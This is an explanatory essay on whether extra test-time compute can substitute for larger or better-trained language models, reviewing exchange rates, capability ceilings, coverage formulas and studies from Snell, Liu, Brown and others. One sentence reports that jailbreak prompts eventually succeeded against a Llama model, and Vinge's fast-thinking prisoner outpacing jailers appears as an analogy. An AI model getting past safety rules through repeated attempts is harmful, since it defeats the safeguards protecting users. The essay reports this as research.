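# Does thinking longer substitute for being smarter? The evidence from test-time compute in language models

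## What it means to think longer and what it means to be smarter

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue any text it receives. This ability is enough to answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Developers can get better answers by building a better model or by letting an existing model compute for longer on each problem. Longer computation has mattered a good deal since 2024, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that governments at the AI Safety Summit initiated, lists it among the causes of the past year's gains. Whether more thinking time can substitute for better thinking is a question about minds in general, and people asked it before they could test it on machines.

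In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called a human-like mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity." He called a mind that surpasses ours in more than speed "strong superhumanity," though he found it hard to say what such a mind would be like. To argue that the two differ, he imagined enormously speeding up a dog's mind and asked, plainly expecting the answer to be no, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

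The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". As evidence that quality is a separate property, he pointed to elephants and whales, whose brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains but which reason far less well. He thought some problems would lie "beyond the direct reach" of both speed and numbers, but that each form could in time develop the technology to create the other two. A fast mind of ordinary quality might therefore be unable to solve a problem itself but able to design a smarter mind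 that could.

### How a language model spends its time

A model reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. To produce a token, it runs all the text so far through a fixed series of calculations, called layers, to get a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's parameters are the numbers that govern these calculations. Training sets them, and they don't change while the model works on a question. A model's size is its number of parameters, which ranges from about a billion in small models to a trillion or more in large ones.

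A rule of thumb gives the cost. For each token, each parameter enters into about one multiplication and one addition, so a token costs about 2 operations per parameter. An answer of T tokens from a model with N parameters therefore costs about

x ≈ 2 × N × T

operations. A model with 7 billion parameters spends 14 billion operations on a token and 14 trillion on an answer of a thousand tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters spends ten times as much on an answer of that length. For the price of one answer from the large model, the small one can write ten thousand tokens, or ten separate answers of a thousand tokens each. (The rule leaves out the work of looking back over earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. Some models also switch on only part of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only that part.) This spending is the model's test-time compute, which many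 papers call inference compute, as opposed to the computation that went into training it.

More tokens help because a model has a fixed number of layers, so if it must answer in its very next token, it has only a fixed number of steps in which to find the answer, however hard the question. The brain has a similar limit. According to Bostrom, anything it does in under a second can use little more than a hundred operations in sequence. People get around the limit by taking longer and writing things down, and models do much the same. For example, a model multiplying two large numbers can write out the partial products, and each line it writes becomes input for the next. This intermediate text is its chain of thought, and it serves as working memory. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, mostly by reinforcement learning on problems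 with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward. Many reasoning models have a setting for reasoning effort, such as low, high or max, which changes how much the model thinks without changing its parameters.

Extra compute can go into a single deep attempt, which McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) call serial scaling in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, or into several shallower attempts, which they call parallel scaling. Parallel scaling produces multiple candidate answers, so it needs a way to choose among them. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) treats this selection mechanism as part of the method. The choice is easy when there is a checker, which is anything that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It could be a set of tests that software must pass, a program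 that verifies proofs, or a second model that scores answers, though a second model can itself be wrong.

*VerilogMonkey* (2025), a study of models that write circuit designs, distinguishes two requirements for success, coverage and precision. Coverage is the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct, and precision is the ability to pick out that attempt. Coverage after k attempts is also called pass@k. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of being correct, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, ten attempts include a correct answer about 40% of the time, and a hundred attempts do so more than 99% of the time. But about ninety-five of those hundred answers are wrong. Without a checker, the usual fallback is a majority vote, which fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong.

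### Old terms and new ones

The older vocabulary applies fairly well to language models. A longer chain of thought resembles a faster mind given the same amount of time as everyone else. Many parallel attempts resemble a group, and a larger or better trained model resembles a better mind. But these comparisons are inexact in several ways that affect what an experiment can prove.

How long a model thinks should be measured by computation rather than by time. A faster chip produces the same tokens sooner without changing the model's score. Speed improves performance only if someone uses the saved time to generate more tokens. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. Speed helps that prisoner because the deadline is set in the jailers' time, so the prisoner can do more thinking before it arrives.

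A person with a thousand years to think would also learn, but a model working on a question has fixed parameters and carries forward only what it has written down or still has in its context. Writing about immortality, Vinge argued that even a mind that learns would, if its capacity stayed constant, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. Bostrom made a similar point about a sped-up human mind, which with limited memory must eventually forget one thing for each new thing it learns. If language models have such a limit, their scores should eventually stop rising, however long they think.

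The comparison with a group is weaker still. Parallel attempts are closer to one student sitting the same exam a hundred times, with the same gaps in knowledge each time and no way to divide up the work or correct one attempt with another. Bostrom's collectives draw part of their strength from members with different skills. The line between thinking longer and making many attempts is also not very sharp. In *Superintelligence 5*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) suggested that whatever a group can do, a comparably fast single mind can do at least as well, since it can try varied approaches one after another. A long chain of thought can likewise contain several attempts, most of them abandoned.

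A model may be "smarter" because it has more parameters, because it trained for longer or on more text, or because its developers found a better training method. These factors can vary independently, so a recent small model may well beat an older one several times its size. Comparing two sizes from one model family therefore tests something narrower than comparing this year's model with last year's. Reasoning models are the hardest to classify. Their training changes the parameters, which makes it a gain in quality, but much of what they gain is the ability to use a long chain of thought. Bostrom anticipated some of this in an endnote, where he called the distinction between speed and quality "anyhow blurred" in AI systems that do not imitate the brain.

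### Exchange rates and ceilings

The distinction between thinking longer and being smarter is blurred, but we can still measure it. Grace proposed drawing a curve for each task that shows how performance rises with the speed, number or quality of the minds working on it. In her example, someone working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner. She saw no obvious way to multiply quality by ten. We don't need to for language models, because models of different quality already exist and we can compare their curves.

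Write s(m, x) for the score of model m when it may spend x on test-time compute. The score can be the share of problems solved or the result on a single task. For one model, the plot of score against x is its capability curve. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, set out in a July 2026 note on such metrics what the curves would look like if models differed only in cost. Each new generation would move the curve to the left by a constant factor. For a weaker model A and a stronger model B, that means

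s(B, x) = s(A, k × x) for every x.

The number k is how many times as much test-time compute the weaker model, A, needs to equal the score of the stronger model, B. If k is 10, A can get every score that B gets by using ten times the compute. Being smarter would then only reduce the compute needed for a given score, and thinking longer could fully substitute for it. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the compute by ten, the two models' score curves would have the same shape and stand a fixed distance apart.

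METR gives a reason to doubt that real models behave this way. Newer models seem to improve results disproportionately at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any budget. METR bases this partly on McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models gain mainly in reliability and in reach, the set of tasks a model can solve at all within the largest budget tested. If quality is distinct from thinking time, capability curves should level off at different heights, which are the models' ceilings.

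Two invented pairs of models show the difference. The stronger model has the same curve in both pairs, and only the weaker model changes. Scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Compute allowed (units) | Weaker model, pair with a constant exchange rate | Weaker model, pair with different ceilings | Stronger model in both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| 10 | 25 | 25 | 45 |
| 100 | 45 | 38 | 65 |
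| 1,000 | 65 | 40 | 80 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 40 | 88 |

In the pair with a constant exchange rate, the weaker model always needs ten times the compute to match the stronger one's score. In the other pair, the rate also starts at 10, for a score of 25%. To reach 38%, the weaker model needs 100 units of compute and the stronger needs about 4.5, a rate of roughly 22. At 40% the rate is near 180. Above 40% there is no rate, because the weaker model can't reach those scores with any amount of compute. The two pairs give identical results up to 10 units, so an experiment that stopped there could not show whether the rate stays constant, however carefully it was run.

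In the cases between these, a weaker model can match a stronger one on every problem by using more compute, but the exchange rate gets worse as problems get harder. The weaker model might need five times the compute on school exercises and five thousand times on research questions. The coverage formula shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the stronger model solves a problem in half of its attempts and the weaker one in one attempt out of ten thousand. The weaker model then needs about 6,900 attempts, and a checker, to match the stronger model's 50% chance on its first try. If the weaker model succeeds only once in a billion attempts, it needs about 690 million.

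In principle, such a problem is within the weaker model's reach, but so is almost any other. Bostrom noted that an average person with unlimited time and scrap paper could carry out, step by step, any computation that a superintelligence could. It does not follow that this person could have come up with general relativity. What matters, he wrote, is what a system can achieve "with finite memory and in reasonable time". Ceilings and reach should likewise be defined relative to some largest budget, and an exchange rate of a billion is in practice a ceiling.

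A better model might also gain more from each extra unit of thinking. Vinge allowed for this when he added that a dog's mind might yield something different if someone cleverly rewired it before running it at high speed. Suppose two models both score 20% with one unit of compute, but each tenfold increase in compute adds 5 percentage points to the weaker model's score and 15 to the stronger model's. The weaker model then needs 100 times as much compute as the stronger one to reach 35%, and 10,000 times as much to reach 50%.

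Detecting this requires comparing the models at the same score, not at the same budget. In the table's pair with the constant exchange rate, both models need exactly a tenfold increase in budget to go from 25% to 45%, so the stronger one gains no more from thinking longer. A comparison at the same budget would suggest that it does, because going from 1 unit to 10 adds 15 points for the weaker models and 20 for the stronger. Comparing at equal scores also avoids having to decide whether equal gains in points are equally valuable. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. This doesn't affect an exchange rate, which compares only the budgets the models need to reach the same score.

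The exchange rate depends on the unit chosen for x. If a model ten times larger than its rival reaches the same score with a tenth of the tokens, the exchange rate is 10 in tokens but 1 in operations, because each of the larger model's tokens takes ten times as many operations. METR allows money, tokens or time on the axis, and experimenters have used all three, so exchange rates from different experiments may not be comparable.

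How an experimenter spends the compute can also change the shape of the curve. METR notes that someone who expects to work for a week goes about a job differently from someone who expects to work for a day, and an agent that knows its budget may do the same. If so, the score halfway through a long run is a poor guide to what a run half as long would have achieved. Flat stretches need particular caution because, as McFadyen and colleagues warn, an apparent plateau may come from a time limit or a cap on the number of turns in the test itself. A curve that stops rising is evidence of a ceiling for one model under one way of spending compute, and another way might still raise the score.

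## A small model given more computation against one fourteen times larger

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) gave an early estimate of how much thinking can substitute for quality. Jones trained about 200 neural networks of different sizes to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The networks used AlphaZero, a method that combines a network's judgement of a position with a search through possible continuations. Searching more before each move is equivalent to thinking longer. On a nine-by-nine board, a network given ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Jones had assumed that search needed much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation was that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training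 has to improve play in all of them. Hex suits this trade unusually well because a program that has the rules can simulate every continuation without error and tell who has won. A language model working on a maths problem usually can't check its steps or its answer this way.

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied this question in language models. A revised version (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They compared PaLM 2-S*, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, testing both on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. They chose maths because they expected extra compute to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty is in drawing inferences from it.

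The small model answered each of the 500 problems 2,048 times. The problems were then divided by the share of correct answers into five equal groups of increasing difficulty, from level 1, which the model solved most often, to level 5, which it solved least often. These levels predicted the benefit of extra compute better than MATH's own difficulty labels did.

### Revising and searching

The small model had two ways of using extra compute. One was to revise its answer repeatedly. Asking a language model to correct itself does little for its reasoning, so Snell and colleagues trained the model to revise, using sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. At test time, the model wrote one answer after another until the compute budget ran out, each time seeing its latest four. Revision turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a scorer or a majority vote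 picked the final answer from the whole chain.

The other way was to search for a solution using a second model that scores each step. To train this scorer, the researchers had the small model finish solutions many times from a given step and recorded how often it reached the right answer, which the scorer then learned to predict. They first tried training on a public set of human ratings, but these covered solutions by GPT-4, and the resulting scorer too readily gave high scores to wrong solutions from PaLM 2. In beam search, the main search method, the small model writes several possible first steps, the search keeps the few with the highest scores, and the model continues each of those in several ways. This repeats until the solutions are complete.

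The baseline for both was best-of-N, in which the model writes N complete answers independently and the scorer picks one. Beam search did better than best-of-N on small budgets and worse on large ones. On the easiest problems, its results got worse as the budget grew, apparently because a thorough search finds text that the scorer overrates. Some of the solutions the scorer picked repeated empty steps, and others were only a step or two long. Beam search was consistently better than best-of-N on levels 3 and 4, but no search method made meaningful progress on level 5 at any budget. With revision, a single long chain worked best on easy problems, while a mix of several chains, each started afresh, worked better on harder ones.

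Since the best method varied with difficulty, Snell and colleagues chose the method separately for each difficulty level. In the revision experiments, this beat best-of-N with a quarter of the compute, for example 64 answers against 256. In the search experiments, it nearly beat best-of-N with 16 answers against 64. They report a gain of more than 4 times in the abstract but 2 to 4 times in the discussion, and the lower range seems the safer summary. Neither figure includes the compute used to sort the problems by difficulty, which took 2,048 answers per problem, eight times the 256-answer budget. They also tried sorting by the scorer's ratings, which doesn't require knowing the right answers but still takes 2,048 answers per problem. The advantage of this version shrank at high budgets in the search experiments.

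### The matched budget

A smaller model saves compute twice, once in training and again on every answer. Snell and colleagues asked what would happen if the small model could spend all of the savings on thinking. Suppose the small model has N parameters, trains on D tokens and will write A tokens of answers over its working life if it answers each question once. Training costs about 6 operations per parameter per token, against 2 for answering, because the procedure must also work out how to adjust every parameter. A model M times larger that trains on the same text and writes answers of the same length costs, in total,

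M × (6 × N × D + 2 × N × A).

If the small model spends c times as much on each answer as it would on a single attempt, its total is

6 × N × D + c × 2 × N × A.

Setting the two equal and writing R for A/D, the ratio of answering tokens to training tokens, gives

c = M + 3(M − 1)/R.

The first term comes from answering, and the second is the saving on training, spread over all the answers the model will ever give. A model that answers few questions has a small R, so it can use a lot of computation on each. R might be far below 1 for a model used mainly to generate training data for its successor, and far above 1 for a popular product.

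The published formula differs slightly because Snell and colleagues count 4 operations per parameter for each answering token instead of 2, since the scorer must read everything the model writes. This halves the second term to 3(M − 1)/(2R). For each of the three values of R they tested, the table gives the small model's computation budget at M = 14, as a multiple of the computation for a single attempt, and the outcome when it used revision. They merged the five levels into three for this comparison.

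| R | Allowance, no scorer | Allowance, scorer included | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 502 | 258 | small model won | small model won | small model won |
| 0.40 | 112 | 63 | small model won | small model won narrowly | small model lost |
| 11 | 18 | 16 | small model won | small model lost | small model lost |

At the lowest R, the small model's accuracy on easy problems was 21.6% higher than the large model's, in relative terms. It was 3.5% higher on medium problems at the middle R and 37.2% lower on hard problems at the highest R. The small model did worse with search under the step scorer. Its accuracy on easy problems at the lowest R was 19.1% higher than the large model's, but on medium and hard problems at the two higher values of R it was more than 30% lower, and in one case 52.9% lower. In the other cases, the two models were within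 6% of each other. Snell and colleagues concluded that test-time and training compute are not exchangeable one for one.

R describes how people will use a model and has no bearing on how well the model thinks. Here it only sets the point on the small model's capability curve where the comparison is made, so we can turn the table into rough exchange rates. The large model answered each problem once, without a scorer, which took 14 × 2 = 28 operations per small-model parameter per token. Counted at 4 operations per parameter per token, the small model's allowance was about 2, 9 and 37 times as large in the three cases. With revision, the exchange rate was therefore below about 2 on easy problems, between 2 and 9 on medium ones and between 9 and 37 on hard ones. This is the intermediate case between a constant rate and a ceiling. For search on level 5, the flat results look more like a ceiling,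 at least within the budgets tested.

Part of this pattern comes from how the problems were sorted. A problem counts as hard because the small model fails at it, which leaves the large model plenty of room to do better. Had Snell and colleagues sorted by the large model's failures, the small one would probably have looked less bad on hard problems. Other choices favoured the small model. Snell and colleagues used the true answers to sort the problems, and they gave the large model one attempt, with no revision or search. A model of intermediate size that thinks moderately long might do better on the same total budget, but the experiment did not test this. Snell and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the findings extend beyond mathematics and other easily checked work.

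### One billion parameters against 405 billion

Within months, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger size gap in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* They gave small open models up to 512 attempts per problem, used scorers to guide or select the attempts, and compared the results with those of large models that answered once. On the same 500 MATH problems, now known as MATH-500, Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.2% and the 405-billion-parameter version scored 71.4%. Snell and colleagues cite this work as an independent reproduction of their main finding.

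The margin is four problems out of 500, well within chance. On AIME 2024, a harder competition with 30 problems, the 1B model solved three and the 405B model seven. The 1B model had solved five with a smaller budget, so a test this short is weak evidence for either model. The evidence is stronger for a model with 3 billion parameters, which beat the 405B model on both tests, scoring 75.6% on MATH-500 and solving nine AIME problems.

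But the small models had help from a scorer, and how much help depends on the scorer's size. Liu and colleagues used scorers with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters and do not say which one they used when the 1B model beat the larger one. Their best result for a 7B model from Alibaba's Qwen family is 91.0%, exactly the score they report elsewhere for that model with a 72B scorer. With a 7B scorer, it scored 88.0%. The headline results therefore probably rely on the largest scorer too.

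If a 72B model scored the small model's answers, the result depended partly on that larger model's ability. The 72B scorer came from a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics. Even the general 72B version scored 83.8% on MATH-500 in a single attempt, 12 points more than the 405B model with which the 1B model was compared. The scorer also adds computation. Reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one, so a 72B scorer uses about 72 times as many operations as a 1B model on the same text. Liu and colleagues calculate that the 3B model used less compute on its answers than the 405B model did, 3.07 × 10^17 operations against 4.25 × 10^17. If the 3B figure excludes the scorer, adding a 72B scorer would raise it about 25-fold, to roughly 18 times the 405B model's total.

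We can use their results on MATH-500 to roughly separate what the small models did themselves from what the scorers added. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | One plain answer | Majority vote | With a scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3B | 41.4 | 58.4 | 78.2 |
| Llama 8B | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
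| Qwen 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

Majority voting among its own answers raised the 1B model's score from 26.0% to 39.0%, and using the scorer raised it to 66.2%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from the scorer, which is a separate model. Scores also rose with the scorer's measured skill at finding faulty steps. With some of the weaker scorers, the 8B Llama model did worse using search than using a simple majority vote. To a considerable extent, then, the scorer's quality makes up for the small model's weakness, and extra thinking time explains less of the gain than it appears to.

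I would not be right to dismiss the result entirely, however.

The scorer wrote none of the solutions, so the 1B model produced every step of the correct ones. It could evidently generate correct solutions to most of these problems but could not tell them from wrong ones. The scorer also doesn't need to be larger than the model it helps. The 7B scorer raised the 7B Qwen model from 76.8% to 88.0%, and the scorer in Snell and colleagues' experiment took no more computation to run than the small model itself. The objection that the small model's gains come from a better scorer is therefore strong for the comparison between the 1B and 405B models, but much weaker for Snell and colleagues' comparison.

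Liu and colleagues also gave the 405B model less help, allowing it only one answer per problem and no scorer. The 72B Qwen model gained 8 points when it received the same help as the small models, so the 405B model would probably have gained as well. Among models that all had scorers, size still mattered at the low end, where the 8B Llama model finished 14 points ahead of the 1B. In the Qwen family, size made almost no difference from 7B to 72B. Thinking time may have made up for size there, but it is equally possible that 91% is about the highest score the test and the scorers allow.

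### Small models without an outside scorer

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, May 2026) tested a small model without such a scorer. It compared Llama 3.1 8B with the 70B model of the same family on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects. The extra compute for the 8B model went to four methods: majority voting, self-revision, debates in which several copies read and respond to one another's answers, and a "mixture of agents", in which layers of copies merge the answers of the layer before. Every 8B set-up scored below 53%. The 70B model scored 64.3% with one plain answer, which took less compute than the most heavily scaled 8B set-ups. With equal compute, the best 8B set-up was about 13 points behind.

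Wunderlich and colleagues also mixed the two sizes. When 8B copies proposed the answers and a 70B model merged them at the end, the score was 52.9%, against 51.2% when the 8B model did everything. With the roles reversed it was 69.6%, and with 70B models throughout it was 71.4%. Using the 70B model for the final merge therefore added less than 2 points to the 8B model's score, while a scorer added 27 to that of Liu and colleagues' 1B model. But the 70B model received only the last layer's merged answers, whereas a scorer can sift hundreds of separate attempts and, in a search, guide each of them step by step.

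This is good evidence that extra compute alone often fails to close a ninefold gap in size, but it doesn't establish a limit on what extra compute can do. The budgets went up to only about 20 times the compute of a plain answer, far short of the hundreds of attempts in the mathematics experiments. MMLU-Pro also requires much factual knowledge, which a model can't produce by thinking longer. And Wunderlich and colleagues ran both models compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which they suspect hurt the 8B model more.

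For the 70B model, they found that 15 to 20 times the compute raised accuracy from 8.4% to 17.4% on questions that the model got right less than a quarter of the time, but by only 2.2 points on questions that it usually got right. Snell and colleagues, by contrast, had found almost no benefit on their hardest level. The two findings are compatible if the "hard" questions in the newer study include many that the model can sometimes solve. Extra attempts seem to help most on these questions, and much less on those that a model always or never solves.

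The choice of method can matter as much as the amount of compute. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) generated more than 30 billion tokens with eight open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. No method was best for every model. Widening the beam search, guided this time by the model's own probabilities instead of a scorer, left scores flat or lowered them. On AIME 2024, the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters solved 33.3% of problems with beam search and 83.3% with a majority vote among eight answers, using a similar number of tokens, so testing only beam search would have understated what the model could gain from extra compute.

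Models also differed in whether longer reasoning helped them. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B was right 45% of the time when its chain of thought was long and 22% when it was short. DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, was right 48% of the time with long chains and 61% with short ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute such differences to training methods, which they think determine how long a model can reason coherently. If they are right, the benefit of extra time depends partly on the model's quality, and it would be hard to give a single figure for how much extra time makes up for a weaker model.

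Their results include another comparison between a small model and a large one. With eight votes each, Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, beat the 235B model, which had no reasoning training, on all three sets of AIME problems, by 90.0% to 83.3% on the 2024 set. The larger model was slightly ahead on the science questions, by 70.7% to 69.2%. But the 235B model was limited to 5,000 tokens per answer, while the 32B model could use up to 32,000, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size, training and thinking time.

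### Which model to train

All these comparisons take the models as given. Snell and colleagues assumed that the small and large models train on the same amount of text, so the smaller one simply needs less compute. A developer could instead use the compute saved to train the small model for longer. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out the best choice when the compute budgets for training and for answering are both fixed. The usual guideline, named after the Chinchilla model, is about 20 training tokens per parameter. It is meant to produce the best model for a given amount of training compute, and it ignores the compute needed to use the model.

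Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. They found that a model that will make many attempts at each question should be much smaller than the guideline suggests and should train on far more text. In one of their tests, which requires the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, and the best conventionally trained model, with 455 million parameters, scored 27.3%. Both models used the same amount of computation for training, roughly 3,100 tokens per parameter for the small model and 21 for the large one. They also had the same amount of computation for answering, enough for about 27 attempts by the small model and 2 by the large one. The small model also scored higher on all seven other tests, though on some of them both models scored below 2%.

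The 37-million-parameter model was trained on more text, so it used as much training compute as the larger model, and thinking time alone doesn't explain its better result. The result also comes from very small models on simple tasks. The scores measure coverage, so achieving them in practice would require a perfect checker.

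## Many attempts by a weak model, with and without a checker

The 37-million-parameter model's scores measure coverage, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. If each attempt at a single problem independently succeeds with chance p, all k fail with chance (1 − p)^k, so coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table shows coverage, in percent, for three problems of very different difficulty, and the average over the three.

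| Attempts | p = 20% | p = 1% | p = 0.01% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | 0.01 | 7 |
| 10 | 89 | 10 | 0.1 | 33 |
| 100 | 100 | 63 | 1 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 63 | 88 |

If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once rises from near zero to near one around 1/p attempts. The average across problems rises more steadily, by 15 to 26 points with every tenfold increase in attempts, because the model begins to solve harder problems by the time it is almost certain to solve easier ones.

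### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, make 10,000 attempts at each problem in four collections: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics problems (MATH), competition problems restated as theorems for the proof checker Lean, and programming contest problems (CodeContests). They also had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, make 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects. To resolve an issue, the model must edit the project's code so that it passes the project's tests.

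Coverage rose on all five tasks. DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the software issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several attempts by a weaker model could also cost less than one by a stronger model. When every model used the same supporting software, five attempts per issue by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total. One attempt per issue by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39, and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

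These figures also show how much the issues differed in difficulty. DeepSeek's model needed 250 attempts at each issue to solve 56% of them. If every attempt at every issue had had the same 15.9% chance of success, five attempts at each would have solved 58%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the slow climb. They took Brown and colleagues' data on Pythia, a family of small open models, attempting 128 MATH problems. On each problem the chance of failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, but the average over all the problems followed a power law:

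−log(average coverage) ≈ a × k^(−b),

where a and b are constants for a given model and set of problems. When coverage is high, the left side is roughly the share of problems still unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law appears when, and under mild assumptions only when, the density of problems near p = 0 is itself proportional to a power of p, namely p^(b − 1). If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the share unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so b is 1 and doubling the attempts halves what remains. If b is 0.3, far more problems crowd near zero and each halving takes ten times as many attempts. On a single problem with p = 1%, by contrast, every 69 further attempts halve the chance of failure.

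The power law therefore depends on the collection of problems as much as on the model. Without a tail of very hard problems, it should disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues found such a case in data on prompts meant to make models break their safety rules. Every prompt eventually worked against one Llama model, and the average success rate rose faster than any power law. Where the tail is long, accuracy can rise very slowly with more attempts. METR quotes figures for AlphaCode, an earlier system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near zero with one attempt to over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million.

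Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts and found that models from one family had curves of about the same slope, shifted sideways. This means that, with a perfect checker, a weaker model needs a roughly constant multiple of a stronger model's attempts to match its coverage. On three of the four tasks that the Llama models attempted, the 8B model covered more problems than the 70B when both had the same amount of computation.

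The pattern did not hold on CodeContests, where the 70B Llama was almost always the better use of compute. More attempts raised the share of problems solved by Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, from 0.02% to 7.1%, but all eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved nothing in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training.

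Some of the largest gains may also overstate what the models can do. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH with ten thousand tries, where an attempt counted as correct if its final answer matched. Many of those answers are short numbers, which a model could easily hit by luck in that many tries. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions in which the 8B Llama had answered a grade-school problem correctly, and judged the reasoning sound in 96 of them. But that model is fifty times the size of the Pythia model, and the problems were easier.

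Adding a different model helps only modestly, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of the 8B Llama and Google's Gemma-7B across MATH problems. Splitting the attempts between the two gained 1.6 points; it would have gained about 5 if their failures had been independent. Together, 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark, left 26 of its 500 software issues unresolved.

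### Choosing without a checker

Someone who wants an answer must still find the right one among the attempts. On MATH, the 8B Llama's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing a final answer: a majority vote, the highest score from a scoring model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. They write in the body of the paper that the gains stop at about 100 attempts, and in the abstract that they stop at several hundred, so by either figure at least 9,000 of the attempts barely improved the result.

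Bay and Yearick (2026) explain why voting stalls in *When More Sampling Hurts*. With enough votes, the winner is the answer the model gives most often, so the score levels off at the share of problems on which that answer is right. On some problems, voting does worse than a single attempt. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. A vote among a thousand attempts is then almost never right, even though coverage is practically 100%.

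In a published dataset, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered each of the 500 MATH-500 problems 256 times. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, reached 88%. Voting, which picks the most common answer, levelled off at 45% accuracy by about 64 answers. The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but on many of the others its errors varied enough that the right answer was still the most common.

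A scoring model doesn't have this limit, because it can in principle pick out a right answer that appears only once. The scorer that Brown and colleagues used evidently couldn't do this, but the scorers in the small-against-large tests improved results far more than voting did.

### Checkers that make mistakes

For software, the usual checker is a set of tests, and some wrong programs pass them. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a function that should return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's version also turned decimals into whole numbers, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

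Their objection to repeated attempts is that such errors set a ceiling. Suppose a model keeps trying until a solution passes and then submits it. More attempts make it likelier that something passes, but they don't make it likelier that what passes is right. If an attempt at a problem is correct with chance p, and the tests accept every correct solution and a share f of the wrong ones, a solution that passes is correct with chance

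p / (p + f × (1 − p)).

Stroebl and colleagues provide realistic values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They count 58% of the tasks as easy (p = 87%) and 42% as hard (p = 13%). The tests accept a quarter of the wrong solutions. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the following percentages of tasks solved.

| Method | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
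| One attempt, no tests | 87 | 13 | 56 |
| Up to 5 attempts | 96 | 33 | 70 |
| Unlimited attempts | 96 | 37 | 72 |
| Unlimited attempts, tests accept only 1% of wrong solutions | over 99 | 94 | 97 |

The weaker model gets nearly all of the possible gain from its first five attempts. More attempts won't let it match a stronger model that solves more than 72% of the tasks on its first try. Better tests raise this limit a great deal.

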